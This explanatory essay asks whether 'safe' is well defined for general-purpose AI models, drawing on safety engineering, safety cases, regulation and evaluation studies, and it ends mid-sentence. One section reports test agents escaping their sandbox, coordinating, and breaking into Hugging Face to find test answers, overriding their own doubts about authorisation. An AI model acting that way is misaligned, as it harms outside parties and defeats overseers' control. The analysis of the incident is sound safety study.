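# Is safety a well-defined property of a general-purpose AI model?

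## What it means to call a model safe, and who asks for proof

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and infant cribs expect manufacturers to show that their products are safe. Some researchers, and more cautiously some governments, now want the same from companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Those companies' best-known products are built on general-purpose models, which are trained AI models that can do many kinds of task and have no single fixed use. The same model can draft a letter, repair a payroll program and answer a question about viruses. Critics argue that "safe" has no meaning for such a model, so no developer could meet the demand for proof. Others reply that the word is clear enough once someone has named a harm, a range of settings and a level of risk they will accept. Judging between these views requires some vocabulary, mostly from safety engineering, and an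 account of what people have asked developers to show.

### Models and systems

A model is only one part of the product most people use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses OpenAI's products to explain the difference. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access, connections to other applications and content-processing software. A system may also contain a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, and software that lets the model plan ahead and take actions on a computer. In general, a system is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters, monitoring and access rules. The system's deployment context is who uses it, for what, with which tools and in what surroundings.

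One model can be part of many systems. A retailer can pay for access to another company's model and build a customer-service chatbot on it, with or without its own filters. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model and run it without the developer's filters and monitoring.

General-purpose models lack a single intended use because of how developers train them. In the first stage of training, a model learns broad patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. The training objective is typically basic, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and developers don't specify individual tasks such as repairing payroll programs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers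 therefore discover what a model can do after they have trained it, whereas an aircraft designer decides beforehand what a part is for. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, can adapt a model to one field, such as reading radiology images, but the original version remains general-purpose.

### Harm, hazard and risk

In traditional safety engineering, harm meant physical damage, first to people's health and then to property. Engineers have more recently added psychological damage and damage to the environment. A hazard is a situation or capability that could lead to harm. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) gives the example of software that misreads a "slow down" road sign in fog. The misreading can cause injury only if the car keeps its speed, the road ahead requires a lower speed, and the driver, if there is one, fails to intervene.

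Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and the usual formula multiplies the two:

risk = likelihood × severity

Suppose one kind of accident kills one person and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. Another kills 1,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year, yet many people would want stronger precautions against the second. Expected deaths alone can hide this difference, and engineers often grade likelihood and severity separately. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites the scales of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. The likelihood scale runs from "frequent", for failures with a chance above 1 in 1,000 per year, to "incredible", for those below 1 in 10,000,000. The severity scale runs from minor injuries to multiple deaths.

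### Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

On this view, something can be called safe even if it can do harm. Habli, who works on the assurance of autonomous systems at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". A speaker who uses this definition still has to specify what nearly every word in it covers.

Habli takes "use" to mean the algorithm in its technological, physical and social context. That context includes the software and hardware around it, the roads or wards where it operates, and the people who work with it, including whether a doctor can spot a biased diagnosis. It also includes staff shortages that lead a hospital to rely too heavily on the tool. Habli treats safety as a property of this whole arrangement. A system that reads road signs can perform well on clean signs but fail on one with a few stickers,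 so its test results from one town may be a poor guide to its performance in the next.

Causation can be direct, as when software steers a car, or indirect, as when a diagnostic tool advises a clinician who makes the final decision. Habli would trace it along the whole supply chain, from collecting training data to what users do with the output. For a general-purpose model, that chain usually includes at least one other company, and often a user whose purpose the developer never learns.

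Which harms count is also unsettled. Habli notes that discussions of AI have broadened the term to include discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions, and wants all of these addressed alongside physical injury. Engineers also distinguish harm by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. By that convention, using a model to help make a biological weapon is a security event, although it is among the first things that people worried about "AI safety" mention. A person who calls a model safe may therefore mean only that it is safe from accidents, while a listener takes the claim to cover malicious use.

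Habli accepts that risk is likelihood multiplied by severity but denies that the result is an objective quantity, because it depends on uncertain judgments about the training data and how people will actually behave with the tool. For a narrow tool, such as the sign reader, engineers can still work through the hazards one at a time, though not easily. General-purpose models are much harder to analyse, for two reasons. First, their developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, which leaves the analyst without a context to analyse. Second, even when a company picks one use, it often lacks the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm. More disclosure could fix the second problem, but only the first bears on whether the word "safe" has a meaning.

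"Unacceptable" raises the question of who accepts the risk, and in exchange for what. Habli treats this as a social decision in which the people exposed to a risk, or representatives such as regulators, should take part. The acceptance threshold is the highest level of risk that still counts as safe. Two people could agree on every fact about a model, including the probability of each harm, and still disagree about whether it is safe because they hold it to different thresholds. "Safe" is therefore relative to a standard, but it still has meaning, because the disagreement disappears once both people state their thresholds.

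Finally, nobody can be certain that a system is free from unacceptable risk. Engineers instead say how confident they are that it is, which depends on how well the protective measures work and how much the engineers don't know. Habli thinks gaps in knowledge are an especially large part of the problem with AI.

As worded, Habli's definition describes a use of AI as safe or unsafe. It easily covers a hospital's use of a diagnostic tool, but it applies to a newly trained model, not yet in use, only if someone can say which uses to count.

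### Safety cases

Engineers commonly use a safety case to explain why they are confident in a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers have long written them. Lee and colleagues describe three components. A claim is "a true/false statement about a property of a particular object". Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results or operating data. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

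For a bank that wants to put a chatbot on its website, the main claim might be that the chatbot will not show one customer's account details to another. A supporting claim could be that the model receives only the records of the customer who has logged in. The argument is that a model cannot reveal records it never received, supposing it did not see them in training either. The bank's evidence would be its software design, its access logs and the results of tests in which people tried to extract a stranger's balance. A reviewer can attack any of these pieces separately, perhaps because the logs cover too short a period or the testers were not very good.

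The method is harder to apply to broader claims. In older fields, Lee and colleagues write, engineers could start from a fixed specification, list the ways a system might fail and trace each to its parts. Developers cannot read the inner workings of a large model in that way, and a change of prompt or some fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that earlier tests missed. Often there is also no certified standard of correct behaviour to test against, so the argument becomes that the new system is no worse than whatever it replaces. If the bank rents its model, the supplier may also update it without notice, and the safety case then no longer describes the system in use.

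### Who asks for proof

Critics object to the demand that a developer show a model is safe before releasing it, or even before training it. Wasil and colleagues set out one of the more explicit versions of this demand in 2024 and called it affirmative safety. A regulator would list categories of risk and set an acceptance threshold for each, and the developer would have to present a case that its activities keep the risks below those thresholds. Finding no sign of danger would not be enough. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on earlier flights, and Feynman observed that surviving the damage before did not guarantee surviving it again, unless engineers completely understood the fault.

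Wasil and colleagues base their approach on industries such as nuclear power, where developers must show that a reactor design is expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Their figures for AI are only illustrative. They suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for severe cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and AI-enabled biological weapons that lead to a major global security risk. The suggested limit is 1 in 10,000 for widespread increases in discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

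They would accept evidence from a model's outputs over a large and varied set of inputs, including inputs from testers trying to make it misbehave, and from the model's internals. They describe a test in which a developer must examine the internals of two models that give identical answers and work out which one always follows instructions and which does so only when it infers that someone is paying attention. They also hope for training methods with mathematical guarantees, and they would ask about the company's protection against theft of the weights, its safety culture and its emergency plans. In 2024 they acknowledged that much of this was not yet possible. Models were highly vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

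The proposal calls a developer's activities "safe" when each listed risk stays below its threshold, but its illustrative thresholds are incomplete. The reactor figure is a rate per year of operation, while the figure of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons has no period or unit. It could apply to each model, each developer or each year, and the total risk to the public would differ greatly between these readings if ten developers each released several models. A regulator could easily fix this, but would still have to say what counts as a "major global security risk".

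US arrangements at the end of 2026 are looser, apart from statutes and bills, such as California's SB 1047, that name catastrophic outcomes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework* includes "safe" among the qualities an AI system should have, but it is voluntary and, as Wasil and colleagues note, does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A presidential order of June 2026 invites companies to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the government gained no power to approve or block a launch, so a developer does not have to prove to anyone that its model is safe.

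The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls operate as intended, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are working. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems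 they identify. The accord is not law, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future legislation.

In December, the White House set deadlines in a statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company must have an internal team and an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed minimum to audit against. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

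"Model safety" also covers more than the auditor assesses under the accord. The auditor assesses whether controls work, but a control can work as intended while the model carries a serious risk that no control addresses. The accord begins to define safety by naming several kinds of hazard, but neither Mascellino's account of it nor the December statement includes an acceptance threshold.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not settle who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules, but the worry seems sound. If an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and reports favourably, customers may take the report as an endorsement of everything outside that scope too.

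Anthropic's way of meeting its pledge shows what a fuller assessment might involve. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The evaluators are to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks of building the company's models. This is closer to a safety case than to a certificate, though how much risk would be too much is a separate question.

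### The question

Suppose two such auditors examine the same model. One tests whether it helps a novice make a chemical weapon, finds that it does not, and writes "safe". The other finds that it breaks into computer networks when given the right tools, and writes "unsafe". Both may have done their work properly, and no further fact about the model would show which of them was wrong. A claim in a safety case has to be either true or false, and it isn't obvious that either auditor has made such a claim. Can "this model is safe" be true or false as it stands, and if not, what would have to be added?

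## The argument that "safe" has no meaning without a use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case against bare claims such as "this model is safe". In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that people have to "specify a particular context" before they can ask a meaningful question about safety. On this view, each of the two auditors would have to say what the model was for and who was using it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the field assumes, without noticing, that danger is located in the model. Companies make this assumption when they test models for dangerous behaviour before release, as do researchers when they try to make trained refusals harder to evade and policymakers when they look for an amount of training computation above which a model is risky enough to regulate.

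### The phishing example

The essay's main example is phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to click a link. A real colleague could send the same words. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show to the model that writes the email. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails aimed at a particular person. They argue that the only way to make a model refuse this work is to make it refuse to write emails, which would also rule out harmless uses such as marketing.

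Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. Whether a piece of text does harm often depends on facts outside the text, such as where a link leads.
2. A model has only the information that people give it, and a malicious user can hide or invent the relevant facts.
3. The model therefore cannot always tell a harmful request from a harmless one.
4. If two requests look the same to the model, it can only answer both or refuse both.
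5. Refusing both would give up too many legitimate uses.
6. So a useful model cannot prevent misuse by itself.
7. So safety is not a property of models, and a question about safety has no meaning until someone specifies a context.

For phishing, the reasoning as far as step 6 is convincing. An incident in July 2026 showed the same problem from the defender's side. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in and wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first submitted large numbers of real attack commands to leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines.

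OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for cyber defence. OpenAI thus learned the missing fact, who was asking, from outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) recommends this kind of remedy. It accepts that a model without reliable real-world information cannot make informed decisions in grey areas, partly because attackers can invent context in the chat.

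Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to disinformation, where it also works well. Even a model that refused to write anything false could accurately summarise news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

Their example of biological weapons is less convincing. They point out that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They add that most of an attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. But a phisher needs only an ordinary email from the model, whereas making and using a biological weapon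 takes many steps. A model could obstruct the project by refusing help with a single step, if that step was essential, rarely had a legitimate purpose and was hard to complete without the model. The essay's claim about "most" questions doesn't settle whether such a step exists, which is a question about biology.

### Exceptions and later views

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves limit the argument. Their essay is mainly about misuse, which they take to include cheating on homework as well as crime. They think the argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. They leave aside reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they say studying models makes sense. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used. Their main example is AI-generated child sexual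 abuse material, which they want models to refuse to produce.

Narayanan and Kapoor had also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected. A model cannot verify that the person depicted has agreed, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. They call this a worthwhile trade-off, one that many developers make and can try to enforce within the model. The model also lacks the relevant fact when it is asked to write an email, but refusing all emails would be hard to justify because it would sacrifice more legitimate use. Step 5 therefore depends on a judgment about how much legitimate use to give up, which people can make differently for each harm, so it cannot support a general conclusion about what "safe" means.

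The essay's recommendations also rely on claims about particular models and harms. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They want outside testers, who have less reason than developers to avoid bad news, to find out what attackers could do with the latest models. They also want people to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model's release adds to that from existing models and other technology. They and their colleagues had judged the marginal risk of models with published weights to be low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that the cybersecurity finding is now badly out of date, but it could become outdated only because it was a meaningful claim in the first place.

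Their more recent work puts less weight on the slogan in the essay's title. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study how institutions can adapt to advanced AI. They favour a "broad portfolio of defenses", of which aligning models is "only one part". They think the most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that does not depend on every model behaving well. A reader can accept this advice about where to put effort and still think that claims about a model's safety have meaning.

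### Motors, laptops and metal rods

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits Narayanan and Kapoor with the idea that safety belongs to applications, but he draws a different conclusion from it. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Examining the motor will not show whether the blender is safe. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, Ng argues, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Ng concludes that governments should regulate applications rather than the technology. He therefore opposed SB 1047, the California bill that would have made developers of large models potentially liable for catastrophic misuse.

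Ng also made the practical objection that nobody knew how to build a model that people could not adapt to harmful uses. Jailbreaks worked even on well-protected commercial models, and anyone with an open model's weights could fine-tune away its refusals (the AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a similar point about altered models). This objection assumes that "safe" has a meaning, because claiming that developers cannot meet a standard of safety presupposes that such a standard exists.

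In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), Ng used a laptop as the example instead of a motor. People can use a laptop well or irresponsibly, and Ng considers "laptop safety" an obviously flawed notion. The example is a poor one because manufacturers have recalled laptops whose batteries could catch fire, and such a laptop is dangerous however its owner uses it. A motor can likewise overheat at the load its maker rated it for. Examining the motor can show that a blender is unsafe, but not that it is safe, because the blades and the lid matter too. Engineers who study system safety, such as Nancy Leveson, put more weight on how parts interact.

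David Manheim, who researches risks from AI, compares language models with a metal rod. A manufacturer can rate a rod for a certain load, over a certain time and within a certain temperature range, and engineers can then test whether it passes for a given purpose. Language models have no comparable specification of what they must do, what they must not do and where people may use them. Manheim infers that attempts to verify a model's safety are meaningless without a standard. He also argues that a model is unsafe if its developers release it without saying what it is safe for, showing that it passed a relevant standard and warning against other uses.

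The two claims in that inference do not fit together easily. If "safe" has no meaning for a model without a standard, "unsafe" should have none either. Moreover, the lack of a standard for a rod makes it reckless to build the rod into a car, but does not weaken the rod. The conclusion makes more sense as a rule about the burden of proof, under which people should treat a model as unsafe until its developer has shown what it is safe for. The affirmative safety proposal of Wasil and colleagues contains a similar rule.

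Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, went further in 2024. They argued that nobody can adequately test a system without a defined scope, and that developers should therefore not build such a system. Their target was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI meant to handle any task a person can. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites them among researchers who question the values and scientific standing of claims about AGI. Whether developers should avoid building a system because they cannot test it depends on how much harm the system could do. Most people would accept an untested poem generator but not an untested reactor controller, and a general-purpose model might be used as either.

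Ng wants lawmakers not to regulate general-purpose models, while Gebru and Torres want developers not to build systems of unlimited scope. Both positions start from the fact that such a system has no fixed use, so that fact alone is not a reason to prefer either one. They differ over who should bear the risk of not knowing what the system will do. Ng would leave that risk with the people who build and use applications, along with anyone they harm. Manheim, Gebru and Torres would put it on developers. Each position needs a separate argument about fairness or the size of the risks, because neither position follows from the meaning of "safe".

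### Three readings of "safe model"

The move from step 6 to step 7 is the weak point in the argument, because "safe model" can mean at least three things. To separate them, let R(m, s, h) be the risk of harm h when people use model m in setting s, and let t(h) be the acceptance threshold for that harm.

The statement "m is safe" is incomplete in the same way as "salt dissolves", because it doesn't specify a setting, harm or threshold. Salt dissolves readily in water but hardly at all in cooking oil. Solubility is still a clear concept, because a chemist can name the liquid and the temperature and then measure how much salt dissolves. In conversation, the missing details are often obvious. A parent who asks whether a chatbot is safe probably has a child's use of it in mind. In a law or a company announcement, the details may not be obvious, so the writer has to state them.

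A second speaker might mean that the model is safe in every setting and against every harm:

for every s and every h, R(m, s, h) ≤ t(h)

This statement has a clear meaning, but it is false of almost anything useful, including a kitchen knife and an email program. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against this reading, writing that a model nobody can misuse is as unrealistic as a computer nobody can use for bad things. They also tell testers not to bother asking whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes". The question must have a meaning if it has an answer. The phishing example shows that a sweeping claim of safety is false, but step 7 requires it to be meaningless.

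The most useful reading names one harm, h*, and a range of settings, S:

for every s in S, R(m, s, h*) ≤ t(h*)

S might cover every adult who uses a company's chatbot through its website, including those who lie about what they want. Once the speaker has also stated a threshold, only the model is left to specify. The statement will be true of some models and false of others, which makes it a property of models in the ordinary logical sense. Similarly, a fire door's rating describes how long the door resists a fire of a stated intensity. The rating is a property of the door, even though it depends on the kind of fire specified.

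The same approach resolves the disagreement between the two auditors. Both findings can be true, and they seemed contradictory only because each auditor shortened a specific result to one word.

Critics can still object that nobody can write down S for a general-purpose model, because new users, tools and tricks keep appearing, and that a developer may choose a range of settings that leaves out the awkward ones. This is a serious practical problem that may leave many safety claims untested or too narrow to be of much use, but it does not make them meaningless. A claim about every adult user of a website has a definite meaning even if no tester could examine them all. To show that safety is incoherent, and not just dependent on context, critics would need to show that nobody can state any useful range of settings. The phishing example does not show this, because its setting and harm are clear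 enough for readers to see that the model fails.

Researchers who agree that safety depends on context often treat this as a problem of specification. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, supported by the US National Science Foundation. Participants found no single concise definition of safety and agreed that the harm from an action depends on its context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance, and one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous cars that all make the same mistake. The participants still set out to find requirements that account for context and that computers can analyse. Such requirements already exist for simple machines. For example, a small drone must not hit the ceiling.

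The same workshop report adds that safety goals can conflict, and sometimes there is no common scale on which to compare them. Suppose one model is better than another at refusing to help with chemical weapons but worse at protecting private data. People could establish both facts beyond doubt and still have no agreed way to say which model is safer overall. Each claim is true or false once it is completed, but together the claims may never give a single verdict, which is another reason to distrust the word "safe" on its own.

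On this analysis, the critics are right about a regulator who asks a developer only to prove that a model is "safe", but their argument does not apply when the regulator names a harm, a range of settings and a threshold. The proof may still be impossible, and the requirement may be a bad idea, but the developer knows what it would have to prove.

### Replies from O'Keefe, and from Ng

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with a post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to reduce a risk by changing the model, and sometimes by changing the system or the deployment context. He adds that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they say that aligning models and testing them for dangerous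 behaviour are not useless.

O'Keefe's point is about where to act, not what "safe" means, but the two are connected. If developers change only the model and the risk falls, then the risk depends partly on the model. In the notation above, R(m, s, h) changes when m changes, even though s and h stay the same. If safety depended entirely on the context, changing the model would not have reduced the risk.

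In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) accept that alignment often depends on context and on people's preferences, but they want developers to treat capability control, meaning hard limits on what a model may do, as a separate goal. The limits should hold even when someone is trying to get round them. Developers could impose them by controlling the training data, by altering the model's internal workings or by filtering inputs and outputs, which acts on the system around the model. Whether any of these methods is strong enough is an empirical question, but a hard limit does not depend on inferring what a user intends. A model with no knowledge of explosives cannot help a bomber who lies about his purpose, but it is also no use to a mining engineer who needs that knowledge.

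Ng made a concession that helps the other side more than O'Keefe's reply does. In the essay about laptops, Ng writes that safety does not always depend only on how people use a thing. An unsafe aeroplane has a large chance of an accident "even in the hands of an attentive and skilled pilot" because of how its makers built it. Ng also wants safe cars, blenders and dialysis machines. Ng could say that these are all applications and that an aeroplane, unlike a model, has a known purpose. But Ng calls such an aeroplane unsafe because competent people can use it properly and still come to harm. That test is not specific to aeroplanes, so it also applies to a model that does serious harm while a careful expert is using it for a legitimate purpose.

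### The break-in at Hugging Face

An OpenAI evaluation came close to testing the tool analogy in July 2026. The company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. The test set AI agents (models that plan and take actions on a computer) to work on flawed programs inside isolated virtual machines. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking because it wanted to find the limit of the models' abilities. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through a server that did. They found a previously unknown flaw in the server, used it to get online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

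Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), citing investigations by OpenAI and two outside research groups, reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server and obtained some private data, though Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the attack was pointless even as cheating, because most of the agents already had the answers they needed. Some kept going because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, but OpenAI's version didn't check this.

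The severity of an episode like this depends heavily on context. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The cause is harder to reconcile with the critics' argument. When an attacker uses a model to write a phishing email, the attacker supplies the harmful purpose. In this case, the only hacking OpenAI's staff asked for was of the test programs, and the company describes the attack as an example of dangerous actions "that no human directed".

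The agents also had the information that would have justified stopping, unlike the model in the phishing example. One agent's written reasoning described the attack on an outside company as "arguably unauthorized", then appealed to the goal of solving the task. Another noted that its instructions concerned a test target and not the real Hugging Face. It paused, then resumed after a different agent posted the word "GO".

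The 2024 essay's argument holds up fairly well in this case, because the essay said it was weaker for accidents and reward hacking, and OpenAI describes the online search for solutions as reward hacking. Ng's broader statement about AI, that "how someone chooses to use it determines whether it is harmful or beneficial", holds up less well. OpenAI chose to use its models for a legitimate purpose, a security test, and another company still suffered a break-in.

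The critics' best answer is that the surrounding system gave the agents their access. Horatau (2026), writing as a security engineer, makes this case in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. Every agent could reach a shared component connected to the network, a familiar failure of isolation. Designers of secure software have long assumed that someone will eventually escape from an isolated environment, so they add further barriers and monitoring. In Ng's terms, the pilot was skilled but not attentive. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) add a political reason to look at the system in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. If investigators concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect the design of the test environment and managers' decisions, they risk giving the company a defence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) present their position in *The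 AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

OpenAI's findings strongly support the system explanation. An internal team had seen signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant those signs were. The company had monitors that checked agents' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software.

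The model still mattered, because although several models took part in the tests, one internal research model drove most of the attack. This comparison is rough, since agents that used a lot of reasoning effort were also much more involved. OpenAI's review of that model's training history gives more direct evidence. During one training run that contributed to the model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools became more common. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the later cheating more likely. Besides changing how it isolates models, the company is now changing how it trains them, which it would have little reason to do if the fault had been only in the network.

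A 100-fold reduction also doesn't establish how much risk remains. If the rate fell from one run in 10 to one run in 1,000, a company that made 10,000 runs could still expect ten attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agents can reach and on a threshold that someone has to choose. Still, OpenAI provides most of the details that the word "safe" leaves out, including a specific harm (compromising infrastructure) and the test conditions. OpenAI's measurement also shows that the same model can have two very different rates, so anyone who quotes one has to specify the software and instructions used with the model.

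## What is being called safe: the model, the system or the use

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI compared one model in two setups. Other researchers have kept the model m fixed in R(m, s, h) and tried many more settings s. If a safety score depends mostly on the user or the instructions, it is a poor measure of the model alone.

### One answer, different users

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and it suggests slightly smaller portions, at least 1,200 calories a day and regular exercise. This is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that testers cannot judge advice without knowing who will follow it.

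Their study covered eight themes in health and personal finance, such as managing debt, with six questions on each. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, illness and isolation. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then with a client's profile in view. Kempermann and colleagues report these mean scores, with health advice before the slash and financial advice after it:

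| What the rater knew | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 / 5.0 | 5.1 / 4.9 | 5.0 / 4.6 |
| Low-vulnerability user | 5.4 / 5.8 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.1 / 5.4 |
| Medium-vulnerability user | 4.5 / 4.9 | 4.2 / 4.7 | 4.0 / 4.4 |
| High-vulnerability user | 3.0 / 3.2 | 2.9 / 3.0 | 2.8 / 2.9 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The answers were the same in every row, so the drop of about two points for the most vulnerable users came entirely from what the rater knew.

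Real users often mention their circumstances, so the researchers ran a second experiment, adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. They chose the facts in two ways, by asking professionals which mattered most for safe advice and by asking regular chatbot users which they would be likely to mention. The two groups largely agreed. With more facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than the rating for a generic user.

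The main weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against experts' judgments, and a rater that reads about chronic illness and debt may mark down almost any answer. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges on requests that people had already labelled safe or unsafe. The judges became more accurate when the researchers explained slang that was too new to be in their training data. But when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges mostly kept applying their own. An AI rater may therefore apply a threshold for acceptable answers that nobody chose. The two-point drop suggests that o3 did take the profiles into account, but it doesn't establish that a doctor would agree with the lower scores or that anyone would come to harm.

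Context affects the judgments of human raters as well as AI raters. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired harmful-looking requests with descriptions of who was asking and in what circumstances. A question about forcing a lock, for example, is less worrying from a student locksmith than from someone who has just described an ex-partner's flat. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, there were 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination. Context had a substantial effect on their judgments (p < 0.0001). However, the researchers designed the contexts to be safe or unsafe, so some effect was almost guaranteed, and the result does not show how often context matters in ordinary use.

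Researchers who study real conversations often lack a full picture of the user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applied the generic-user version of Kempermann and colleagues' method to ChatGPT conversations from four countries in the Global South. The AI judge saw the last five exchanges of each conversation but had no separate profile of the user. If the pattern in *Safe for Whom?* is real, such scores will make advice look safer than it is for the people most at risk.

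### One model, different instructions

The instructions can matter even more than the user. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models as email agents that decided, without human review, whether to follow the link in a message. Each model handled the same 2,000 emails under 10 sets of instructions, for a total of 220,000 decisions. An AI model wrote the emails, half of which were legitimate and half of which were phishing attempts with real malicious links.

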